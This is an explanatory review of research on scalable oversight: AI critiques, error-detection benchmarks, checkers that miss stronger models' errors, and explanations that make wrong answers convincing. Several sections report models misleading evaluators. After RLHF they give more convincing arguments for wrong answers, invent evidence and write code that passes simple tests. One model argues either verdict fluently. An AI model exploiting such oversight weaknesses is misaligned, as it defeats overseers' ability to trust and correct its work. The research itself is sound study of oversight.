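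Critique-writing improved with scale even though its gap with the model's private judgment stayed constant. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, although those summaries were harder to fault. People found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% of the worst models'. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concluded that scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing. This conclusion is about the GC gap, the gap between generation and critique. Critiques can improve more than generation and still be just as far behind the model's private judgment.

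The CD gap is also an imperfect measure of unspoken knowledge. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might learn that summaries in a particular writer's style tend to attract criticism, which would improve its judgment without giving it any flaw to point out. The person rating the critiques can also narrow the gap, because a model can raise a doubtful objection and rely on that person to reject it.

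### Critiques as help for people

Saunders and colleagues then asked paid workers to list the flaws in summaries, with or without eight critiques from the best model. Workers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries instead of 54%, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and the largest increase was in complaints about missing content. Finding gaps in a summary by comparing it with the passage is much easier than noticing that a scientific paper never mentions preregistration.

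The workers might have accepted whatever the model suggested. To test this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they hid in each. Other workers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the objections valid when workers had help and 73% when they did not, so the extra objections were about as accurate as the rest. Even with critiques, workers missed more than half of the hidden flaws, in a task that took people no more than about ten minutes.

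### Judging a solution and locating its error

Summaries have no answer key, and most people can evaluate one without special training. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five harder datasets in which experts had identified the errors:

- Modified TheoremQA has 95 problems in mathematics, science, engineering and finance. GPT-4 planted an error in a worked solution to each, and the researchers reviewed and revised the results.
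- GPQA Diamond Plus has 191 advanced science questions. GPT-4 drafted a flawed solution to each, and experts, most of them with doctorates, rewrote most of the drafts to make the errors subtler.
- Adversarial MedQA uses GPT-4's own answers to medical exam questions, chosen so that most were wrong. Clinicians described the errors. The tests used 222 questions with reasonably reliable answers.
- CELS has 452 arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. At least two experts reviewed every sentence, and the tests left out sentences on which they disagreed.
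- Python650 has 648 programs, half of them with a bug that GPT-4 had inserted, along with GPT-4's arguments about whether each program works.

One of these programs should print the heights of the three tallest mountains out of ten, but it skips any height equal to the one before. This was described as harmless in one argument, although a tie would leave a height missing from the output.

Each model judged whether a solution, sentence or argument was correct and, if it was flawed, had to identify the same error as the experts. A Claude model decided whether the tested model's description of the error matched the experts' description. In the table, the first figure is balanced accuracy on the judging task, calculated from the published rates. The second is the share of flawed items whose error the model correctly identified. All figures are percentages.

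| Dataset | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA | 75 / 48 | 77 / 52 | 73 / 58 | 82 / 64 | 88 / 75 | – |
| GPQA | 61 / 31 | 70 / 41 | 67 / 53 | 75 / 65 | 76 / 62 | – |
| MedQA | 62 / 5 | 73 / 30 | 75 / 36 | 87 / 54 | 89 / 66 | 68 / 34 |
| CELS law | 71 / 35 | 76 / 54 | 81 / 80 | 89 / 82 | 70 / 46 | 89 / 59 |
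| CELS surgery | 71 / 45 | 86 / 75 | 84 / 77 | 86 / 82 | 89 / 82 | 91 / 85 |
| CELS Lojban | 71 / 35 | 79 / 53 | 76 / 55 | 81 / 62 | 79 / 72 | 93 / 87 |
| Python programs | 68 / – | 70 / – | 75 / – | 87 / – | 97 / – | 98 / – |
| Arguments about programs | 68 / 33 | 74 / 45 | 69 / 54 | 84 / 61 | 91 / 60 | 93 / 60 |

Recchia and colleagues conclude that recognising a flawed solution and identifying its error are distinct abilities. GPT-4o, for example, came close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at judging the GPQA solutions but was much worse at identifying their errors, partly because it flagged only 75% of the flawed solutions, while the other two flagged more than 90%.

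Dividing the share of errors a model identified by its detection rate gives a rough estimate of how often it could say what was wrong with a flawed item it had flagged. On surgery, where each item was a single sentence, the figure was at least 93% for every model. On GPQA, where the error could be anywhere in a long solution, it was between 46% and 71%. Much of the difficulty may therefore be in locating the error, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Lojban test also used single sentences and the figure there was only 59% to 79%.

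A low score for naming errors doesn't prove that a model found the errors but couldn't explain them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 96% of the flawed GPQA solutions, but it also flagged 62% of the sound ones. A checker that flags this many solutions will reject many flawed ones for the wrong reason. Asking it to name the error exposes these cases, so the naming task is a stricter test of error detection as well as a test of explanation.

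Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly identified more errors than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on every dataset. On GPQA, it flagged slightly fewer flaws but correctly explained 71% of those it flagged, up from 56%. This comparison is the closest thing to a trend, and it suggests that the gap between flagging and explaining can narrow, but it covers only one pair of releases.

Lojban was the only subject on which experts clearly beat every model. Their lead in judging came mostly from accepting sound sentences. The expert accepted 99% of these, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 70%. Claude flagged more of the flawed sentences (92% against the expert's 87%) but could explain what was wrong in fewer of them. The expert reviewed only a small sample of the arguments, so the exact margins are uncertain.

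The other expert scores are not firm upper limits. The MedQA figure comes from individual clinicians, whose answers often differed from those of the clinicians who annotated the dataset. On GPQA, even a model that was shown the correct and flawed solutions side by side agreed with the experts about the first error only 74% of the time, so the 65% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored without this help looks better by comparison.

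The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for a wrong reason. The best model, o3-mini, identified the faulty reasoning in 24% of them, and the human annotators did so in 26%. The low human score suggests that some of the faults were ambiguous. But a supervisor who checks only whether the verdict is right would miss all of these faults.

### Newer models

All five of those models date from late 2024 or early 2025. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) tested much newer ones on 1,858 pairs of machine-learning experiment designs. One design in each pair came from a published paper, and the other was a copy with a planted methodological flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival. The edit typically changed only 2% of the text. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got credit only if it picked the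 sounder design both times. Guessing would score 25%. Opus 4.6 scored 43% and Opus 5 scored 78%. Human reviewers judged about 86% of the pairs valid, so some of the remaining errors may come from invalid pairs.

These models could usually say what was wrong when they chose correctly. The researchers looked at pairs on which a model was right in only one order, since those successes might have been luck. Another model compared each explanation with a hidden description of the flaw. The more capable models identified the flaw in over 86% of these cases, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 76%. Opus 4.6 reached 92%, even though changing the order often changed its answer.

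Explaining a flaw is easier in this test than in real reviewing, because comparing the two designs reveals which passage changed. A good explanation is also not enough. In one example, a model objected to a design for leaving certain failures out of its win rate, then praised the same choice when the designs appeared in the opposite order. Someone who read only one of these reviews could not tell that the model could argue just as fluently for the other verdict. Models also favored flawed designs that gave more detail or followed common practice, and these features could mislead a human reader too.

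Finding the first mistake is still difficult when there is no sound version for comparison. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models looked for errors in their own reasoning, and three Claude models provided the reference answers. Models with at least 14 billion parameters chose a step after the first error in 30% of cases when the reasoning was continuous text, and in 25% when it was split into steps. Correcting a later step leaves the original mistake in place. Some failures occurred because models working with continuous text had to quote the faulty passage exactly. In that format, 27% of attempts to locate an error failed, compared with 0.8% when models only had to give a step number.

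Quoting the right passage isn't an explanation either, because the models that Zhang and Beheshti tested often cited the matching sentence in the correct note too.

### What people know that the model does not

A person who receives a critique still has to decide whether it is right. Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people talking to a model answered questions more accurately than either could alone, which was early evidence that people could supervise more knowledgeable models. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed that experiment and suggested that much of the participants' success may have come from what they already knew, since they could answer the questions they knew and accept the model's answers to the rest.

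This strategy can beat the model without detecting a single mistake in an unfamiliar answer. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right on a share m of all questions, including the same share of those the person knows. Then:

combined accuracy = k + (1 − k)m

gain over the model = k(1 − m)

If the person knows 30% of the answers and the model gets 60% right, together they get 72%, a gain of 12 points. If the model gets 95% right, the gain is 1.5 points. The gain drops to zero once the model correctly answers every question the person can answer. The model's errors on questions outside the person's knowledge all go uncaught, and those are the errors a supervisor most needs help with.

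The evidence for this explanation is the length of the conversations. On factual questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, and those who got it wrong had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. If participants had succeeded by cross-examining the model, longer conversations might have led to better answers. But people ask more about questions they find hard, so the pattern could appear even if asking helped. On reading comprehension, conversation length made no difference, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation does not account for the gains there.

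### Two experiments with unfamiliar questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using questions about law, medicine and Lojban that most participants would not know how to answer. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the model was usually right but sometimes wrong.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on three of the four. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a single round of debate between two models. Participants gave a probability for each answer before and after an open-ended conversation with the model, and typically spent about seven minutes per question.

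Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, which was still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's direct answer. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but this difference was not reliable. When the model's direct answer was wrong, participants were right in 72 of 192 cases (38%), compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

In 40 of those 72 cases, the participant did some real checking by drawing out a contradiction, working out the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation. Participants who had read both arguments did better when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. They also warn that looking for contradictions may stop working on models that are wrong but consistent, or that deceive competently.

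In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had web access and much more time. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they recorded an initial probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

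The list did not help. Participants with it scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. In the first wave of 67 people, the group with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave of 39, after the researchers changed the instructions and began paying $15 for each correct answer. The suggested questions may have been too poor to help, since experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a productive direction.

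Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what you already believe. A participant might confirm one true claim in the explanation and then trust the conclusion more. The experiment can't isolate this cause, because the questions that misled GPT-4 may also have had misleading evidence online. Only a separate group of ten people did the research without first seeing an AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment.

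These experiments do not refute the finding that critiques help, because neither tested critiques that named a specific error, as those in the 2022 study of summaries did. The 2026 version of *Confirmation Bias* also cautions that its null results are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. Because of these experiments, though, future studies should compare assisted people with a person who accepts every answer.

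### The value and cost of imperfect critiques

A critique can be useful even when the critic is weaker than the author, or often wrong. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of a set of olympiad-qualifying mathematics problems critiqued the answers of a model that solved 71.7%. After revising its answers, the stronger model solved 75%. The gain is small, but it shows that a critic can prompt a useful revision without being able to solve the problem itself.

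In that case, the recipient was the stronger mathematician and could in principle ignore bad advice. A person who knows nothing about surgery or Lojban is in a worse position. Saunders and colleagues point out that a misleading critique of good work may look just like a good critique of poor work. Better critiques would help such a person, and so would evidence they can check without expertise, such as an input that makes a program fail.

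False critiques waste the reader's time even when the reader correctly dismisses them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes a survey about AI reviews at a large AI conference. Some respondents valued the reviews for finding technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed. Others complained of factual errors and of long reviews that created extra work. Some also warned that the reviews could mislead the people making decisions.

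Acting on a false critique can make good work worse. *HeurekaBench* (2026) tested AI systems on open-ended questions in biology, with a critic reviewing each answer at the end. A Qwen3 critic with 235 billion parameters helped with poor answers but damaged better ones, and meaningfully improved only seven answers. A smaller model, gpt-oss-120B, improved 16. As generators improve, more of their work will already be sound before review, so a critic that always suggests changes will have more opportunities to damage it.

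Extra detail can also make a checker reject sound work, which is a different danger from a persuasive explanation that makes a wrong answer harder to reject. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by AI overseers on compliance tasks in which the evidence needed to spot an error was always visible. Elaborate records of how the work was done made some overseers confidently reject correct work, but did not make the overseers miss more errors. The records changed how readily they objected, but not how well they told good work from bad.

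A shared critique may also make reviewers less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to show whether the critique anchored the readers or just gave them the same useful information. If it did anchor them, adding more reviewers would do little to catch an error the critique missed.

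## Finding the mistakes of stronger models

Most tests of checkers give older and newer models the same flawed items. But a supervisor has to check work from generators that keep improving, so the errors change too.

### Fifteen models checking one another

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models answer 4,444 problems and check one another's answers. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The problems came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language.

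Each model answered every problem 64 times. Its pass rate on a problem is the share of those answers that were correct, and its average pass rate over many problems measures its ability. Averaging across models instead measures how easy a problem is:

d(x) = average over models of (correct answers to problem x / 64)

A high d means an easy problem. The checkers saw a problem and one answer with its working, but no answer key. They reasoned in writing and then judged the answer correct or incorrect. An answer counted as correct if its final result was right, even if the working contained a mistake, so this standard is easier than the one for proofs in Hard2Verify.

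On easier problems, checkers accepted more of the correct answers, probably because they often solve the problem themselves and compare results. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents with probability 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the color that Alice moved. GPT-4o got 1/5 and rejected a correct answer from a model with only 3 billion parameters.

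This habit can make a checker worse than a coin flip. Suppose a question has three options and the checker always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones, those where the generator picked the same wrong option. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 25%. Zhou and colleagues think this explains why checkers scored below 50% on hard problems in ordinary-language reasoning.

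How often a checker caught a wrong answer depended heavily on which model had written it, but had no clear relationship with the difficulty of the problem. Qwen2.5 72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama 3.1 8B and 17% of those by Qwen3 32B. Nearly every checker showed a similar decline in all three subject areas.

Leniency could account for some of the decline, but probably not all, since checkers accepted only slightly more of the strong generators' correct answers. Even if Qwen2.5's acceptance rate for correct answers had risen from 90% to 99%, for example, its d-prime would have fallen from 1.75 to 1.37.

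One problem shows how a verifier can approve a wrong answer that is better written. Two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. The sum is even if both pick odd primes (25 of the 36 outcomes) or both pick 2 (one outcome), so the probability is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly, but then added in the outcomes with an odd sum and concluded that the sum was always even. Qwen2.5 72B, checking this answer, found the contradiction and worked out the right probability. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 early in its solution, but everything after that was consistent. Qwen2.5 72B repeated this faulty argument and approved it, even though it had solved the same problem correctly when checking Llama's answer.

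Longer reasoning helped only partly. Zhou and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict. These models' detection rates still fell as generators got stronger, but to middling levels rather than very low ones. Pandit and colleagues later saw the same pattern in frontier models' proofs, where the weakest generator's errors were the easiest for all three checkers to catch.

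### When a stronger checker helps

Averaged over all problems, models that were better at solving were also better at checking. Pandit and colleagues similarly found that their ranking of checkers roughly matched the models' ability to solve difficult mathematics problems. But in *Variation in Verification*, the benefit of greater ability depended on the difficulty of the problem:

- On medium problems, with average pass rates of 40% to 50%, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the checker's ability.
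- On hard problems, with pass rates of 10% to 30%, more ability helped little. In mathematics, balanced accuracy rose until checkers could solve 10% to 20% of the mathematics problems overall, then levelled off at about 65%. In the other two areas it barely rose at all.
- On easy problems, with pass rates of 80% to 90%, balanced accuracy rose steadily until the checker's own pass rate on them reached about 90%. Above that level, models with similar pass rates differed widely as checkers.

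The effect of ability on easy problems is "saturated (or uncorrelated)", as the study's introduction describes it, only for the strongest models. These models solve nearly all the easy problems, so they can't be ranked as checkers by how many they solve. The threshold on hard problems is the point where greater ability stopped helping, though it is easy to misread as the point where it started to help.

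Zhou and colleagues then compared GPT-4o with a much weaker checker, Qwen2.5 7B. They measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the answers a checker had accepted. This is the generation-verification gap, with separate models as generator and checker. GPT-4o's advantage was largest on problems of medium difficulty with weak or medium-strength generators.

GPT-4o's advantage over the weaker checker shrank on easy problems, where both recognised correct answers reliably and there were few wrong ones to remove. It also shrank on very hard problems, where GPT-4o's greater ability barely improved its checking. Both checkers missed many errors made by a strong generator, Qwen2.5 72B. In ordinary-language reasoning, each caught fewer than half of its errors, and the weaker checker caught more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o still had slightly higher balanced accuracy because it accepted more of the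 correct answers.

Neither checker raised Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points. That figure alone doesn't show that the checking was poor, because the gain also depends on how often the generator is right. If p is the generator's accuracy, a the acceptance rate and t the detection rate, then:

accuracy after filtering = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − t))

A checker that accepts 95% of correct answers and detects 40% of wrong ones raises a weaker generator's accuracy from 50% to 61%, but a stronger generator's only from 90% to 93%. The gain shrinks even though the checker is equally good in both cases, so the fall in detection rates is better evidence of a problem than the small gains are.

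Zhou and colleagues conclude that replacing a 7-billion-parameter checker with a larger one, even GPT-4o, does not overcome the basic difficulty. Two checkers are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially since neither reasons at length before answering. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 caught most of the flawed steps in frontier models' proofs and raised few false alarms, so at least some of the limits found with GPT-4o were specific to that generation of models.

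Checking can also make a weak generator nearly as accurate as a stronger one. After GPT-4o filtered the answers, the gap in accuracy between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, a reduction of 75.5%. This often-quoted result comes from just 181 mathematics problems with average pass rates of 70% to 80%. On the full set of problems in each area, filtering closed more than 30% of the gap for most pairs of generators. Developers can use filtering to get better answers from a small model, but the gap narrows partly because the checker removes fewer of the stronger model's errors, which is a problem for supervisors.

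### Improving on old errors while missing more new ones

A better checker can catch a smaller share of errors when the model it checks also improves. Suppose that wrong answers are either clumsy, with visible contradictions, or coherent, with one early mistake followed by consistent reasoning. The old checker catches 80% of clumsy errors and 20% of coherent ones, and the new checker catches 90% and 35%. On 1,000 problems, the old generator makes 300 clumsy errors and 100 coherent ones, while the new generator makes 20 clumsy errors and the same 100 coherent ones. The old checker therefore catches 260 of the old generator's 400 errors (65%), and the new checker catches 53 of the new generator's 120 (44%).

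| | Old generator's errors caught | New generator's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Old checker | 260 of 400 (65%) | 36 of 120 (30%) |
| New checker | 305 of 400 (76%) | 53 of 120 (44%) |

The new checker is better at catching both kinds of error. A developer who tested it on the old generator's errors would see detection rise from 65% to 76%. But when it is used with the new generator, detection would fall to 44%, because most of the errors the new generator still makes are the kind both checkers find hard.

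The user is still better off in this example, because uncaught errors fall from 140 to 67. If both checkers accept 90% of correct answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 21% to 8%. The lower detection rate matters more if people give the better generator harder work, so that it makes as many errors as before, or if the coherent errors are the ones that do serious damage.

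The example also shows why a checker should be tested on errors made by the generator it will supervise. *Variation in Verification* did this for 15 generators, but did not follow successive generations of generators and checkers to see which improved faster. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that artificial errors, or errors from another source, cannot replace the generator's own, because a checker that is excellent at catching random errors may still accept the mistakes its generator tends to make.

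In a small example from citation checking, *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well three models detect false references. The models detected only 66% to 73% of the 90 that GPT-5.1 had written, but 92% to 100% of a set built with adversarial methods. Testing on the adversarial set alone would have made the models look close to perfect.

### Does the explanation help the reader?

Models usually give an explanation with their answer, and a reader may rely on it when deciding whether to trust the answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether these explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader, who could be a person or another model, first judges an answer without the explanation and then with it. This sorts the answers into four groups:

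1. wrong answers that the reader missed without the explanation
2. wrong answers that the reader caught without it
3. correct answers that the reader rejected without it
4. correct answers that the reader accepted without it

The score is the average of the reader's accuracy in the four groups after seeing the explanation:

score = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) / 4

Giving each group the same weight prevents a reader from scoring well just by trusting a model that is usually right. A reader who accepts everything gets 0% in the first two groups and 100% in the others, for a score of 50%. The grouping also separates explanations that reveal an error from those that persuade readers to accept an error they had already caught.

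In the main experiments, the readers were three small models: GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. To check whether these models resembled human readers, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 university students and gave them answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems, ten from each group. Each student judged eight answers with explanations and eight without, with up to four minutes per answer and no calculator or scratch paper.

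The models' verdicts agreed moderately well with the students', with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.5. For answers without explanations, the models reached this level only if they reasoned briefly before judging. When they answered immediately, kappa was 0.07. The main experiments therefore allowed brief reasoning when a model saw only the answer, but required an immediate verdict when it also saw the explanation.

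Explanations did not help the students. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them, a difference of about four judgments out of roughly 150, which could easily be chance. The students could probably solve many of the problems themselves, so the result is weak evidence about readers who can't. The study also has no human results for factual questions.

### More accurate models, less helpful explanations

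Zhu and colleagues applied the measure to seven models on five benchmarks. More accurate models tended to score lower on the measure, mostly because readers missed more of their wrong answers. The table shows the results for GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems. The third and fourth columns give the share of wrong answers that readers caught after seeing the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy | Caught, of those first missed | Caught, of those first caught | Overall score |
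|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75% | 47% | 72% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 60% | 76% | 80% |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 88% | 51% | 77% | 79% |
| Grok 4 | 93% | 7% | 50% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 7% | 26% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97% | 22% | 43% | 64% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98% | 16% | 36% | 65% |

When readers saw DeepSeek-V3's explanations, they accepted about three quarters of the wrong answers they had rejected without the explanations. This may be partly because they no longer had a chance to reason. But readers judged the small models' explanations under the same conditions and still caught more than 70% of the errors in that group.

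The trend has exceptions. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick was 90% accurate and had the highest score of the seven models, 83%. The results also don't isolate the effect of size. Zhu and colleagues group Qwen3 with the frontier models, but the version they used has 8 billion parameters, about the same as the three small models, so something other than size must explain its low score on GSM8K.

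They also followed two models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, through several stages of training. One stage was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favor the preferred one. It raised Tulu's accuracy on GSM8K from 66% to 82%. But of the wrong answers that readers had missed without an explanation, the share they caught when given an explanation fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all explanations more fluent, so wrong answers lose some of the cues that would reveal them.

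This fall is in one of the four groups, for one model on one benchmark. The score recovered to 0.656 in the final version of Tulu. Tulu's overall score fell from 0.854 to 0.823 after preference training, then rose to 0.839 in the final version. OLMo's score in this group also fell on GSM8K, from 0.612 to 0.574. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Tulu's score rose slightly, from 0.286 to 0.299. Preference training may hide errors in some settings, but these results don't show that it generally does.

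### Making errors easier to see

Changing only the style of an explanation did not reliably help readers. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations as numbered steps, in more formal language, or more briefly. On GSM8K, all three styles lowered the scores of all three models tested. Adding expressions of doubt to the answers the model was least confident in also did little. Adding them to every answer worked about as well, which suggests that the confidence measures did not identify the wrong answers.

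Two methods that added new information worked better. In the first, called reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares an answer with several alternative answers to the same question, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the explanation to point out the doubtful steps without changing the final answer. On the two mathematics benchmarks, this raised scores by 2 to 8 percentage points. For Tulu on GSM8K, readers caught 61% of the wrong answers they had first missed, up from 42%. The method did not reliably help with factual questions, and it can reveal an error only if some of the alternatives don't repeat it.

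In the other method, oracle-rephrase, a stronger model checks each claim in the explanation, and a rewrite adds a visible note to any claim that is wrong or can't be verified. Scores on two sets of factual questions rose by 3 to 9 points. The fact-checker was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models being checked had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. This approach can't work the same way on the strongest available model, because there is no stronger one to check it. A search engine or a human expert might do the checking instead.

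### Harder errors or more convincing ones?

A strong model could be harder to check without being any more persuasive. If it answers 98% of questions correctly, the few it gets wrong are probably unusually difficult, and a checker might misjudge anyone's answers to them. This is a selection effect because improving the model changes which errors are left to find.

Zhou and colleagues partly controlled for this by comparing detection rates on the same problems for every generator. They kept only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and used one wrong answer per generator for each problem. Most checkers' detection rates also had no clear relationship with difficulty, so harder problems are unlikely to explain the drop from 68% to 17%. They might explain more of the decline for the two checkers that reasoned at length, which detected fewer errors on harder problems.

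Selection can still happen within a problem. A weak model might get a problem wrong in 50 of its 64 attempts, often through careless slips, and a strong model only once, through a subtle oversight. The experiment then compares a typical slip with a rare subtle error. For a supervisor, this is a real difficulty rather than a flaw in the experiment, because the checker will have to find subtle errors. But the remedy depends on why the strong model's mistakes are hard to find. If the mistakes themselves are subtle, the checker needs to be better at the subject, whereas if fluent writing hides ordinary mistakes, rewriting or removing the explanation might be enough. One way to tell these cases apart would be to have weak and strong models write explanations for the same wrong answer.

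Selection is a more serious problem for the comparisons by Zhu and colleagues, because each model got different questions wrong. Sorting the wrong answers by whether the reader caught the error without an explanation controls only roughly for difficulty. Preference training also removed about half of Tulu's errors on GSM8K, presumably the ones that were easier to avoid. The remaining errors may therefore have been harder to spot even if the explanations had not become more persuasive.

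The scores of the most accurate models also depend on very few errors. A model with 98% accuracy gets about four of 200 sampled questions wrong, and these errors must be divided between two groups that together determine half of the score. If 1% of the answer key were wrong, half of the model's apparent errors could be correct answers, which a reader would be right to accept.

### An earlier experiment on training for approval

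*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) made a cleaner comparison by measuring errors only on questions that a model got wrong both before and after training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. Usually a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings and scores the responses during training.

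One task was to answer questions about passages roughly 5,000 tokens long and argue for the answers. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model with a reward model designed for this task and another with a general reward model. The other task was programming, where the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated human evaluators, who had usually written only two or three simple tests in a pilot study. In the main study, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

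| Training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved after training, but their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and their invented evidence more believable. Their programs had fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first and were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become less careful.

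Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later tried to replicate part of the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and their findings cast doubt on what had caused the effect. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models weren't given the passages at all. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check its answers against the passage, so sounding convincing was almost the only way to get a higher reward.

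Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, yet accuracy still did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on other details of the set-up as well as the shortened passages. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions of the experiment.

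The original researchers stood by their claim in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that many developers have to shorten inputs, and said they had withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long document. But their paper mentioned neither choice and presented the set-up as standard practice.

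The human results on reading are still evidence for the narrower claim that a model trained to satisfy a judge who can't see the evidence can become more convincing to people who have only three minutes to look at it. The programming result may hold up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited solution length, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

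## Catching mistakes that the checker shares

A wrong answer can get past a checker that would have given the same answer, even if it isn't persuasive. Suppose that out of 1,000 false claims, model A accepts 50 and model B accepts 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, B will accept about five of A's 50, so it would catch about 90% of A's errors. If B accepts all 50, it catches none of them. B rejects 90% of the 1,000 claims in both cases, so its accuracy score is the same.

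Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put this into a formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that two models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

share both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. More accurate models reduce the first term. But if they also make more similar mistakes, ρ rises and offsets some of that reduction.

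### Whether stronger models make more similar mistakes

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure they call CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

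Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option on a multiple-choice question, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly. A CAPA score of 0 means the models agree no more than chance, and 1 is the maximum. Unlike an older measure, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

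On questions with four answer options, two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate would agree about 81% of the time, and two that are each 50% accurate would agree about 33% of the time. If both pairs agreed on 85% of questions, the more accurate pair would have a similarity of 0.20 and the less accurate pair would have a similarity of 0.78.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five bands by accuracy. They compared each model with those in its band from other developers, so that models built from one another would not distort the result. On both question sets, similarity between models rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so the researchers concluded that difficulty was not the main cause.

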